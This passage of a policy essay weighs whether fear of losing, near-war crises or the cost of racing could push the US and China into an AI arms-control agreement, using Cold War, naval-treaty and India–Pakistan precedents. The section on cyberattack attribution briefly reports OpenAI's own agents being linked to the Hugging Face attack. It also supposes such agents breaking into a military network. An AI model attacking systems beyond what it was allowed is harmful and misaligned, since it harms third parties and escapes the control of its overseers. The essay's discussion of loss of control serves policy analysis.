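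Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, concludes from official Soviet documents that SDI seriously complicated arms control and was not decisive in advancing it. The sequence after Reykjavik fits his reading. On 30 October 1986 the Soviet leadership discussed allowing SDI tests in the air and on the ground, though not in space, but by then the Iran-Contra scandal was about to engulf Reagan. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped tying a deal on intermediate-range missiles to the dispute over SDI, and the two countries signed a treaty abolishing those missiles that December. The treaty on strategic weapons followed in 1991, after Moscow stopped making it conditional on an agreement on missile defence.

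SDI's supporters can fairly reply that the Soviet Union returned to negotiations in 1985, after walking out in 1983, largely because it wanted to restrict weapons in space. Fear of losing therefore helps explain the talks. It explains the arms limits less well, because each came only after Gorbachev stopped demanding that Reagan give up SDI.

### Laggards that preferred to catch up

China has been the side behind in nuclear weapons, and its record is not encouraging for Plan A. In 1963 it denounced the partial test ban as a fraud to preserve the existing nuclear powers' monopoly, and it tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 2020 the Trump administration asked it to join arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, answered that China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, which he knew would not happen. The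 United States then had about 3,800 warheads and China somewhere above 200. China has since built up to around 600.

Fu's answer is close to what the Soviet Union did in the 1960s. It suggests that Beijing might welcome a tie but will resist a freeze that keeps it behind. Plan A takes account of this by helping Chinese companies catch up, which is the concession Friedman expects Washington to resist most.

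A laggard may also sign an agreement and then cheat, as the Soviet Union did after renouncing biological weapons in 1972. A secret AI project might let the cheater overtake a rival that had paused its own work, so a deal with a laggard that fears losing needs at least as much inspection as a deal between equals.

### Would China want an enforced tie?

Plan A assumes that by 2029 the United States will have a significant lead in AI and a large advantage in computing power that makes the lead grow. According to the Astral Codex Ten summary, China would share American worries about safety and would also see an enforced tie as in its favour.

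*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that a rising and confident China is unlikely to conclude within a few years that only one of the most invasive agreements in history can save it. The critic puts the American lead in AI at "perhaps" eight months, and is unsure whether it will grow or shrink, whether AI will advance so suddenly that eight months would be decisive, and whether Chinese leaders would recognise this even if it were true. China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial and humanoid robots, and older types of computer chip.

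Any government would be giving up a lot under Plan A, because each country could cripple the other's computing power, though it would lose its own by doing so. The critic observes that this replaces a vague danger, losing control of AI, with a definite one. Chinese officials might fear that an erratic American president would use this power in an unrelated dispute. American officials might fear that China, whose economy depends less on advanced chips, would gain an advantage if both sides lost them. A dangerous AI project would also be harder to identify than a missile launch, which radar can detect, because the judgment would rest with a panel of experts who disagreed with each other. The critic asks whether the idea is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis", since Plan A leaves the two presidents to settle such disputes by bargaining and threats.

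In his reply, Kokotajlo concedes that his case for why China would want a deal is much weaker if China catches up or doesn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But he adds that the United States would then be more likely to want one, because the side falling behind generally has more reason to deal. He also says that his team debated how much structure to impose on the dispute procedures and would gladly adopt something better.

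He is right about the side that is falling behind, but both sides have to agree to a deal. As China closes the gap, the United States should become more interested in one and China less. Without some fear of the race itself, both will want a tie only when they are almost equal, as in the earlier illustration. His reply is much stronger if both governments fear losing control of AI. In that case, fear of the technology is the main reason to negotiate, and being behind only makes China easier to persuade.

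The SALT talks suggest another possibility, in which each country thinks it is losing at something different. Beijing might fear American AI models, while Washington might fear that Chinese factories and power stations would decide the contest once AI could run robots. In Plan A, the United States trades its algorithms for a lasting advantage in computing power, which is roughly this kind of bargain. It is hard to say whether either government would see its own weakness so clearly.

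### What the gap estimates measure

Most estimates put China six to eight months behind the American frontier, but they don't all measure the same thing. Kokotajlo's six months and the LessWrong critic's eight are informed judgements about the best models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many tests of ability into one index. In January 2026 it reported that since 2023 Chinese models had taken an average of seven months to match the leading American score, with a range of four to fourteen.

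Epoch can score only the models that outsiders can use. American companies often use stronger ones internally for months before release, so the gap between American and Chinese laboratories may be wider than the gap between their released models. Chinese companies could be holding models back too, though most have been keen to publish.

A short lag also does not necessarily mean a good chance of winning. Anthropic attributes China's closeness partly to evasion of American export controls and to "distillation attacks", in which a company trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. A company that keeps up by copying can stay seven months behind indefinitely without being able to overtake the leader. Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that a Chinese company had less than a 20 percent chance of overtaking the American leaders within three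 to five years.

Chinese officials could draw opposite conclusions from the measured seven-month gap, and they can't tell from the gap alone which is right. If following is cheap, they can let American companies pay for the discoveries and need no treaty. But they have a strong reason to stop the race early if a follower can never take the lead and the leader might one day use AI to pull away.

Washington could try to settle the question by widening its lead. Anthropic argues that acting against chip smuggling and distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would also strengthen efforts to engage Chinese experts on safety. Such a lead would probably make Beijing more eager for a tie, but it would also make a tie less attractive to the United States, which would have more to give up. Stalin's example also suggests that a country that is far behind may respond with a crash programme.

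### When the leader is afraid

An American government that thought China was about to win might not seek a truce. In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned on a supposed "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was ahead, and his administration still built a very large missile force. Fear of losing led to negotiations a decade later, under Nixon, when Congress was reluctant to pay for more weapons.

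American arguments about AI have so far followed the earlier pattern. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies used competition with China to resist regulation. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators in 2018 that restrictions on innovations such as facial recognition would cause the United States to fall behind. AI companies can still raise enormous sums for data centres, so a US government that fears losing can support more building instead of negotiating. That would change if money, electricity or public patience ran short. News of Chinese progress might then make the government more willing to negotiate, as Soviet missile construction did in 1971.

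### What Chinese leaders have said about slowing down

Chinese leaders speak about the dangers of AI more readily than critics of Plan A sometimes suggest. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against disorderly competition and compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver will not feel safe accelerating without working brakes. That July, Premier Li Qiang proposed an international organisation for cooperation on AI and said that the technology risked becoming an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

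Ding's driver still intends to go fast, and Li's complaint is about access. A month after Li's speech, the Chinese government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A government with those plans could accept limits on superintelligence if it could keep using ordinary AI throughout its economy. It would be much less interested in a general slowdown, particularly one that began while American companies were ahead.

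## Near-war crises

The American and Chinese governments may each have reasons to keep racing, but neither wants a war. A crisis that nearly becomes a war threatens both at once, including the one that expects to win the race. That makes it an appealing trigger for scenario writers, who would otherwise need a separate threat for each government.

A near-war crisis is supposed to bring rivals to negotiate by suddenly putting leaders who have known war mainly from briefings within hours of one. They open private channels, because the usual ones are too slow or too public, and discover that the other side also wants a way out. Once the danger has passed, their relief helps them settle an issue their diplomats were already discussing.

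Governments are most willing to sign a deal during a crisis, when they are too busy to negotiate one, so their fear of war has to last until the agreement is drafted. In the earlier illustration, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning values racing at 50 − 1060r, where r is now the chance that the race ends in war, and values an even deal at −5. If the leader puts r at 10 percent in the middle of a crisis, racing is worth −56 and it would sign. If its estimate has fallen to 3 percent a few months later, racing is worth about 18 and it refuses.

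### Cuba, the hotline and the test ban

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that a spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. Six days later he announced a naval blockade. On 27 October a Soviet crew shot down an American plane over the island, and American destroyers dropped warning charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. That evening Kennedy's brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey, provided Moscow kept the removal secret. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba.

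During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev struggled to reach each other in time. One of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to arrive in full, and he had some replies read out on Moscow radio because this was quicker. On 20 June 1963, less than eight months after the crisis, the two governments agreed to set up a teleprinter hotline. The crisis explains this agreement well, since slow messages had been part of the danger. But American disarmament proposals had already suggested a rapid link in April 1962, six months before the crisis.

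The test ban also seems to fit the mechanism, although American and Soviet negotiators had been meeting on and off since October 1958, four years before the crisis. Kennedy named a ban as a priority in his letter to Khrushchev on 28 October, the day the crisis ended, and the two men then discussed a treaty in private letters, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The earlier talks had collapsed after another confrontation, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory in May 1960, according to Kimball and Boese in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40*. They resumed in 1961 but soon stalled again over inspections.

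On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev dropped his opposition to inspections and offered two or three a year. He believed an American negotiator had said that about that many would be enough, but the negotiator denied it. The United States wanted more, and within a few months the goodwill that followed the crisis had given way to an argument over the number. Khrushchev still accepted a British and American proposal, made in April 1963, to send senior envoys to Moscow. Kennedy announced their visit on 10 June and promised that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as no other country did.

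On 2 July Khrushchev proposed a treaty that left out underground tests. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that other countries could detect explosions in the air, under water or in space from outside, so the treaty would not need the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin. Averell Harriman, who led the American delegation, had instructions to seek the broadest ban he could get. But when the talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev ruled out even one inspection and compared American assurances about spying to a cat's promise to eat only the mice and leave the bacon. Kimball and Boese add that the Americans telephoned Soviet geophysicists they knew, who were experts on underground tests, and nobody answered.

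The negotiators finished in ten days, and the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August 1963, just over nine months after the missile crisis. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT)* (2016) notes that the signing came 21 days after the talks opened.

The near-war did not make Moscow more willing to accept inspections. The Soviet government went from offering none to offering two or three, then back to offering none. The governments removed the obstacle by giving up on banning the tests that needed inspection.

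### What the crisis added

The Soviet Union had refused this kind of treaty several times. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning atmospheric tests first, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban them without inspections, and in August 1962 their governments offered a similar treaty. Khrushchev rejected that offer about two months before the missile crisis and proposed much the same treaty the following summer.

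The crisis is an obvious explanation for the change, but other developments in between could also explain it. The nuclear powers had completed a great deal of testing, with a record 178 explosions in 1962. Soviet scientists had shown that they could improve weapons through underground testing, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China had become public. The scholars Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, call the treaty "a direct response to growing public and scientific concern" about the damage from tests. If they are right, a similar treaty might have come without the Cuban crisis, though perhaps later.

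The Berlin crisis of 1961 is an unusually good comparison because it involved the same leaders. That summer Khrushchev threatened Western access to West Berlin, and in August East Germany began to build the Wall. The offer from Kennedy and Macmillan came on 3 September, two days after Soviet tests resumed. On 27 October American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing point in the Wall, and stayed overnight. Kennedy used a private channel, through his brother and a Soviet intelligence officer, to arrange for both sides to pull back.

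Two days after the tanks left the standoff in Berlin in 1961, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, at about 50 megatons. The leaders had been through a frightening confrontation and had a working private channel and a simple treaty on offer, yet they reached no test ban. Berlin was certainly less frightening than Cuba, but a more practical difference is that the Soviet armed forces had new weapons to test in 1961 and had tested most of them by 1963.

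The Cuban missile crisis probably gave both leaders a reason to want a visible agreement soon and a correspondence through which to arrange it. It did not produce the treaty's terms or remove the obstacle to agreement. Kennedy also had to win support at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, endorsed the treaty only after he promised extensive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate then approved it by 80 to 19.

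Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, but his government went on building missiles. If he had thought the arms race itself carried a risk near that size, he would have accepted almost any limit on it. Presumably he attributed the danger to the Soviet missiles in Cuba, which he had gotten removed, rather than to the size of the two arsenals.

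The Soviet Union drew a different lesson from backing down. Vasily Kuznetsov, a senior Soviet diplomat, told an American official that the United States would never be able to force it to back down again. Over the rest of the decade, Moscow built the missiles that brought it to parity. It had probably planned many of them already, but the humiliation strengthened the case for them. If China had to give way in a confrontation because American AI had made its defences useless, Chinese leaders might well respond with a crash programme of their own.

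### Able Archer and the question of who was afraid

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Tensions were already high because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner in September, killing all 269 people on board, and new American missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, reported that Moscow had feared the exercise might be cover for a real attack. The Soviet armed forces put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

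Historians still argue about how serious this was. In a May 1984 estimate, American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet leaders had not believed war was imminent. But a secret review for President George H. W. Bush in 1990 concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put relations "on a hair trigger". The historian Simon Miles, working partly from Eastern European archives, has since argued that there was no real war scare. The aircraft alert suggests that somebody in the Soviet command was nervous, but it does not show that the leadership expected an attack.

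The effect on President Reagan is just as hard to establish. On 18 November 1983 he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that somebody ought to reassure them, and in January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech. But he had met privately with the Soviet ambassador in February 1983, nine months before the exercise, and had been saying since 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war. In October 1983 he had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and found it deeply depressing.

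Soviet negotiators walked out of the missile talks less than two weeks after Able Archer ended. The treaty on those missiles came four years later, under a different Soviet leader. Anyone who credits Able Archer with the treaty has to explain both the walkout and the delay. The two governments were also probably never frightened at the same time, because most American officials did not know during the exercise that anything unusual was happening.

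### Collisions at sea and armies on the border

American and Soviet warships spent much of the 1960s shadowing and deliberately obstructing each other. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with two Soviet ships on successive days in the Sea of Japan. The United States proposed talks in April 1968. Moscow accepted in November 1970, the same month a Soviet destroyer collided with the British aircraft carrier *Ark Royal*, killing Soviet sailors. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement on 25 May 1972.

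Under the agreement, ships had to keep clear of one another, signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks on the other side. The two navies met every year to review complaints, even in the early 1980s, when relations were otherwise dreadful. Neither navy gave up any ships. The agreement worked because officers on both sides knew the danger and had to concede very little to reduce it. Even so, reaching it took five years from the *Walker* collisions.

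India and Pakistan, which share a border, have been through more recent crises. In the winter of 1986–87 India held a huge military exercise, Brasstacks, near the Pakistani border. Pakistan moved its own armoured forces forward, and by January both armies were on alert. Officials met within days and arranged a withdrawal. Nearly two years later, on 31 December 1988, the two governments signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations.

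The Brasstacks crisis may have made the agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear facilities more urgent, but it does not explain the agreement's origin. The two countries' leaders had already reached an oral understanding on the subject in December 1985, about a year before the crisis. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had made such attacks easy to imagine. After Pakistan's military ruler died in a plane crash in August 1988, an elected prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, signed the agreement.

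A later confrontation, over Kashmir in the spring of 1990, is a somewhat better example of a crisis leading to an agreement. In April 1991, India and Pakistan agreed to warn each other of large exercises and to keep military aircraft away from the border. Brasstacks had shown the need for warnings about exercises four years earlier, but the two countries agreed to them only after this second crisis.

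At Kargil, negotiation came before the crisis, the reverse of the expected order. In February 1999, nine months after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons, their prime ministers signed the Lahore Declaration and promised further measures, including notice of missile tests. Pakistani soldiers were already crossing the line that divides Kashmir. India discovered them in May, and the two countries fought until July. In October the general who had planned the operation overthrew the Pakistani prime minister. India and Pakistan did not sign the formal agreement on missile tests until October 2005. The crisis interrupted a negotiation that was going well and probably delayed it by several years.

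### How often crises lead to agreements

Researchers who want to know how often crises are followed by arms agreements will probably turn to the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, a dataset of 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. It records how each crisis ended, but the codebook, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003), defines the end as the moment when leaders' sense of threat, time pressure and likely war falls back towards normal. For the Cuban missile crisis, this would include the bargain over the missiles but not the later hotline and test ban. To calculate the rate, researchers would have to match every crisis with the arms agreements its parties signed in the following years.

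Crises in general must rarely lead to arms agreements. Even if 25 of the 512 had, which seems a generous guess, the rate would be about 5 percent. But most of the 512 involved states with no arms race to limit, so the rate should be higher for rivals like the United States and China. Among the crises between nuclear rivals described above, only the Cuban missile crisis was followed within a year by a binding limit, which covered testing rather than weapons.

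Even wars often end without a treaty. About three-quarters of interstate wars in the nineteenth century ended with a peace treaty, but only around 40 percent did in the twentieth, according to *Fall and Rise of Peace Treaties*.

Fey and Ramsay cite a finding that 30 percent of crises between 1918 and 1996 had a mediator. Mediators seem to help. *Mediating International Crises* (Wilkenfeld, Asal and colleagues, 2003) reports that crises with a mediator more often ended in compromise, though mediators may choose the crises that are easier to settle. In 1990 and 1999 the United States could pressure India and Pakistan, but no country has that sort of influence over both Washington and Beijing.

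### Data centres as targets

The AI scenario closest to these crises is the sabotage stand-off, in which each government holds back from a bid for superintelligence because the other could wreck its data centres. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* summarises the idea and lists some measures to keep the stand-off stable. Governments would publish escalation ladders, so that each could predict the other's response to a given step. They would also build data centres far from cities and give each other some view of the activity inside.

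In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. They argue that superpowers will be tempted to sabotage their rivals whatever anyone recommends, and that the sensible course is to turn this temptation into predictable deterrence.

That is a fair answer to the view that governments could simply agree not to make such threats. But some of the stabilising measures would need the cooperation that a near-war is supposed to produce. Opening data centres to a rival also involves the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, since what the rival learned could help it attack the centres. Moving data centres away from cities would reduce deaths in an attack, but that would also make an attack easier to order.

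Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build superintelligence gives a rival reason to strike first. A superintelligence that could disarm a nuclear power would threaten that state's survival, and once finished, a system as powerful as they assume could not be deterred. A rival might therefore attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

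They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such a war, and doubt all of them:

- China might not realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it would not be racing, and America would lose its main reason for doing so.
- America might hide its progress. But China could watch its electricity use, supply chains and researchers.
- China might expect to win. But then the race would be so close that neither side could spare resources for safety.

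Better security against Chinese spies makes force more attractive to China, which has less need to attack if it can keep up by stealing the research. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

If this is right, an AI crisis would be harder to calm than the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy and Khrushchev could postpone their other disputes once the missiles were leaving, and both still had enough weapons to retaliate. In an AI race, a pause in the confrontation would give the leading project more time to finish, so the side behind would face more pressure to strike unless the leader also stopped work and could prove it.

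India and Pakistan dealt with a similar fear by agreeing not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of those sites every January. The United States and China could do the same for data centres. This might be one of the easier agreements to reach after a frightening act of sabotage, since the governments would only have to promise not to attack. But a pact that protected data centres would also protect a project to build superintelligence, and if both sides trusted the pact, it would remove the threat that the stand-off depends on.

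### Whether both governments would see the same crisis

Brecher and Wilkenfeld consider a government to be in crisis when its leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of fighting. Sometimes only one side perceives all this. *One-Sided Crises in the International System* (Hewitt and Wilkenfeld, 1999) reports 109 such crises between 1918 and 1994, roughly a quarter of the total. These were less likely to turn violent, but a government that doesn't notice a crisis can't be frightened by it into negotiating.

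One government could easily see an AI crisis where its rival saw none. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American ambassador showed the United Nations photographs of the missiles. A satellite can photograph a data centre too, but not what the computers inside it are doing. Chinese leaders might conclude that an American company was weeks away from superintelligence and start preparing a strike, while officials in Washington thought the company was training an ordinary commercial model.

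Sabotage would not necessarily make things clearer. If Chinese hackers quietly spoiled a training run, the company might blame its own software. A missile strike on the data center would be unmistakable, but it would start a war. Only a fairly narrow range of actions, such as a large cyberattack whose origin was obvious, would frighten both governments without doing so.

The origin of a cyberattack is often unclear. OpenAI took four days after the Hugging Face attack became public to connect it to its own agents. If the agents had broken into a Chinese military network instead, Beijing would probably have suspected the US government and might not have believed a truthful denial. Such a crisis might be a better trigger for talks about AI than deliberate sabotage, once both governments had established that a system neither of them controlled had brought them close to war.

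The opening moves of such a crisis would also be risky. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues' *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (2024), a study of 300 crises between 1963 and 2019, suggests that early stages may be the most volatile because neither side yet knows what the other will not tolerate. It also finds that governments more often respond to restraint with restraint when the stakes are low. Few stakes could be higher than superintelligence, and neither Washington nor Beijing has told the other how large or capable a project would have to be to lead it to use force.

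A confrontation over Taiwan would be much easier for both sides to recognise. It would also involve AI, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Chinese officials discuss a blockade with those chips in mind. But the quickest remedies would be better communications and rules for ships and aircraft, as they were in 1963 and 1972. The two leaders would agree to limit AI only if they decided that the chips, rather than the island's status, had brought them to the edge of war.

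Shocks change what governments care about. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Chorev and Predd recall that the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolts and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's foreign policy. All three drew Washington further into conflicts, and none led it to an arms agreement. Chorev and Predd want officials to plan for AI shocks because ideas that seem infeasible now may look urgent afterwards. The test ban supports their advice. Harriman could negotiate it in ten days partly because diplomats had spent almost five years finding out which terms Moscow would refuse.

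## The cost of the race and economic exhaustion

Fear of war fades once a crisis ends, but governments have to pay for an arms race every year. Cost could therefore keep two rivals interested in a deal long enough to negotiate one.

In a costly race, each government spends more, its rival matches it, and neither becomes safer, so each extra ship or missile brings a smaller return. Finance ministers ask for cuts, but neither government dares to cut alone because the other would pull ahead. A limit on both lets each save money without falling behind.

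The closer the race, the lower the costs at which the leader would accept an even deal. In the earlier illustration, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would accept one only after costs passed 65. With a 55 percent chance, it would accept once they passed 15.

A costly race can also end with the poorer side dropping out, which gives the richer side what it wanted without a treaty. Or both sides may raise the money through taxes or borrowing and continue the race.

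### Three navies short of money

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning new capital ships, the largest and most heavily armed warships. Britain was paying about £1 million a day in interest on its debts, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, published in The National Interest, reports that the British economy shrank by 9.7 percent in 1921. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, hated the idea of American supremacy at sea, but he told colleagues that entering a building race with the United States would be their biggest decision since 1914. He also worried that Washington might retaliate by demanding harsh repayment terms for British war debts.

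Japan was under even more strain. Its naval budget had grown more than fivefold since 1915 and took almost a third of government spending, and the economy shrank by over 8 percent in 1921. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister, had championed the new ships, but he now said "I am at my wit's end" and admitted that the country could not keep up the pace.

The United States could best afford the race, so its change of policy needs the most explaining. President Warren Harding took office in 1921 intending to finish the naval building programme he had inherited. But in December 1920 Senator William Borah had introduced a resolution calling for talks with Britain and Japan on cutting naval spending, and Congress passed it overwhelmingly. According to The National Interest, this forced Harding to seek talks. Harding told a friendly journalist that he would ask the other powers nicely, but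 "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to it". Henry Cabot Lodge, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, did not believe either country would accept the American offer. The offer led to a treaty even though some of its backers expected it to fail, as happened with Reagan's zero option sixty years later.

The conference opened on 12 November 1921. Charles Evans Hughes, the secretary of state, surprised the delegates by listing the ships that each navy should stop building or scrap. On 6 February 1922, less than fourteen months after Borah introduced his resolution, the governments signed a treaty that fixed American, British and Japanese capital ships at a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Both the leader in the race and the countries behind it accepted a binding limit on the ships they were racing to build.

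### What the codebreakers added

Japan had wanted a ratio of 10:7 with the United States and settled for 10:6. An American codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley had deciphered telegrams from Tokyo giving the lowest ratio its delegates could accept, so Hughes's team knew how hard it could push. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, credits the bureau's work with the lower figure. But the U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History* argues that the same ratio might have emerged anyway, because Britain and the United States both demanded it and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's limit.

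The codebreakers affected Japan's share more than they affected the chance of a treaty. In Fearon's terms, they showed the Americans one end of a bargaining range that already existed. Japan had the weakest economy of the three and would have fallen much further behind if building had continued, and it scrapped far fewer ships than the other two. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Katō also saw the advantage of a limit that made the American fleet smaller.

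Even without the treaty, budgets might have imposed most of the same limits on the navies. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, points out that the treaty followed the existing direction of policy in all three countries. Since 1919 the British armed forces had budgeted on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. The American threat to race may also have been weaker than it sounded, because Congress would not pay even for the ships the treaty allowed. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the actual ratio slipped almost to 5:4:3.

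Still, the treaty gave each government a promise that the others would cut too, which it could not get by cutting its own budget separately. It helped that capital ships were easy to count from outside, and that at the same conference the powers replaced the alliance between Britain and Japan and agreed not to expand many of their Pacific bases.

Despite the savings, competition continued in other types of ship. The treaty left the number of cruisers unlimited, and a conference on them failed in 1927, partly because Britain wanted more tonnage than any American government would pay for. Cost gave both countries a reason to limit cruisers, but they could not agree on the limit. By 1930 they faced an expensive programme to replace old battleships, due to begin the following year. They and Japan agreed to postpone it until 1936 and to limit smaller warships. Japan then left the system, and the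 treaty limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

### A race that Germany gave up

A decade earlier, Britain and Germany had run a naval race that ended without a treaty. Between 1908 and 1912, Britain launched 29 capital ships and Germany 17. Germany's naval budget almost doubled in that time, while Britain's grew by over 40 percent, according to Maurer (2014).

Britain could raise money more easily than Germany. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) recounts how the British government pushed through new taxes in the People's Budget, causing a constitutional crisis. The German central government depended heavily on tariffs and indirect taxes, and landowners fought its attempts to tax inheritances.

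In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, spent two days in Berlin seeking an agreement that would substantially cut German shipbuilding. In return, Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a future European war, which it valued far more than the money it would save by building a few less battleships. Haldane came home without a deal. 1914-1918-online concludes that such talks had no chance of success, partly because Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, could block any agreement.

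Winston Churchill, Britain's navy minister, then made the financial argument in public. He proposed a "naval holiday", a pause in building warships, three times in 1912 and 1913. In the last version, Britain would forgo building four battleships and Germany two, saving £12 million and £6 million respectively over three years. Historians disagree about whether he meant it. 1914-1918-online dismisses the talk of holidays as propaganda, but Maurer thinks he did, though he also needed to reassure Liberals who disliked naval spending.

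Germany refused every time. Its leaders suspected a trick to preserve British superiority, and Tirpitz feared that the idea would appeal to the German parliament. Cancelled orders might also have put shipyard workers out of work. The German treasury did want relief, and Adolf Wermuth, who ran it, resigned in 1912 rather than accept more naval spending. But the Kaiser sided with Tirpitz. Cost can lead to a treaty only if the people who worry about it can overrule those who want to keep building.

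Germany eased off anyway. In February 1913 Tirpitz told a Reichstag committee that he could accept a British lead of about 16 to 10. A popular account in Mental Floss attributes this shift to Churchill's warnings and Parliament's votes for more battleships. The German army also needed money to face France and Russia, and it had long received more than the navy. In 1904 Germany spent £36.6 million on its army and £10.7 million on its navy, according to *Arms Race prior to 1914, Armament Policy* (Brose, 2014).

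In 1913 the Reichstag approved a huge expansion of the army and a one-off wealth tax to help pay for it, so Germany could raise money when its politicians agreed on what it was for. Britain secured its naval lead without an agreement, but the easing of the naval race contributed to a second race on land. An extract in Schools History's *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* argues that German leaders went to war in 1914 because they were convinced they could not win the land race. A government that can no longer afford to compete may therefore decide to fight while it still can, which in an AI race might mean attacking the other side's data centres.

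### The Soviet burden

Many people believe that the cost of the arms race drove the Soviet Union to make peace in the 1980s, but nobody knows exactly what that cost was. The published Soviet defence budget was only 2 or 3 percent of national output, a figure few outsiders believed. The CIA estimated 6 to 8 percent until 1976, when it concluded that Soviet weapons cost much more to make than it had assumed and raised its estimate to 11 to 13 percent. By the mid-1980s its estimate was 15 to 17 percent. The United States was then spending about 6 percent of a much larger economy on defence.

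A fall in the price of oil made matters worse. Oil dropped from nearly $30 a barrel in late 1985 to little more than $10 in mid-1986, after Saudi Arabia raised production. Oil and gas earned the Soviet Union more than half of the hard currency it used to buy foreign grain and machinery. But American and Soviet negotiators had already resumed talks in March 1985, so the fall in the oil price can't have been the reason. It could have contributed to Mikhail Gorbachev's later concessions.

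In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline left Soviet leaders with little choice but to retreat from the rivalry with the West. Growth had been slowing for years, and the country was cut off from the international production networks that were making its rivals richer. Their most telling evidence is that many conservative officials and generals, who disliked Gorbachev's ideas, also accepted that the cost of the rivalry had to come down.

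Robert English replied in 2002 that Soviet decline made some change likely but did not determine what kind. Soviet leaders could have tightened discipline at home and continued the confrontation, as some of Gorbachev's rivals would have preferred. English gives much of the credit to reform-minded intellectuals who had spent decades developing a different view of the West. Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), traces particular decisions, including Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear tests, to Soviet scientists who had long worked with Western colleagues.

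The spending figures partly support English and Evangelista. By the CIA's estimates, Soviet defence spending kept rising until 1988, after the two countries had signed the INF Treaty. The treaty saved little money because most of the defence budget went on other things. Gorbachev's first large saving was a cut of 500,000 troops, which he announced in December 1988 without waiting for a treaty. But the reformers might never have got a hearing if the economy had been healthy. Soviet leaders probably concluded from the cost that the old policy had failed, and the reformers supplied a new one.

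The pressure was also very uneven. Congress had stopped increasing the American defence budget by the mid-1980s, but the United States was far from exhaustion. The Soviet case therefore shows how cost can change the weaker side's policy, but it offers less evidence of how cost would persuade the leading side to stop.

### Who pays for the AI race

After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Fortune reports that Amazon has since raised its plan to about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reports that Alphabet's new plan is $195–205 billion. The original $725 billion equals a little over 2 percent of American output, far below the share of Soviet output that the CIA thought went to defence.

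JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) compares the resources of the two countries.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI capital spending by companies, 2025 | $490 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of the world's AI venture capital, 2025 | 75% | 5% |
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 4,670 TWh | 10,707 TWh |
| Generation added since 2019 | 221 TWh | Over 2,500 TWh |
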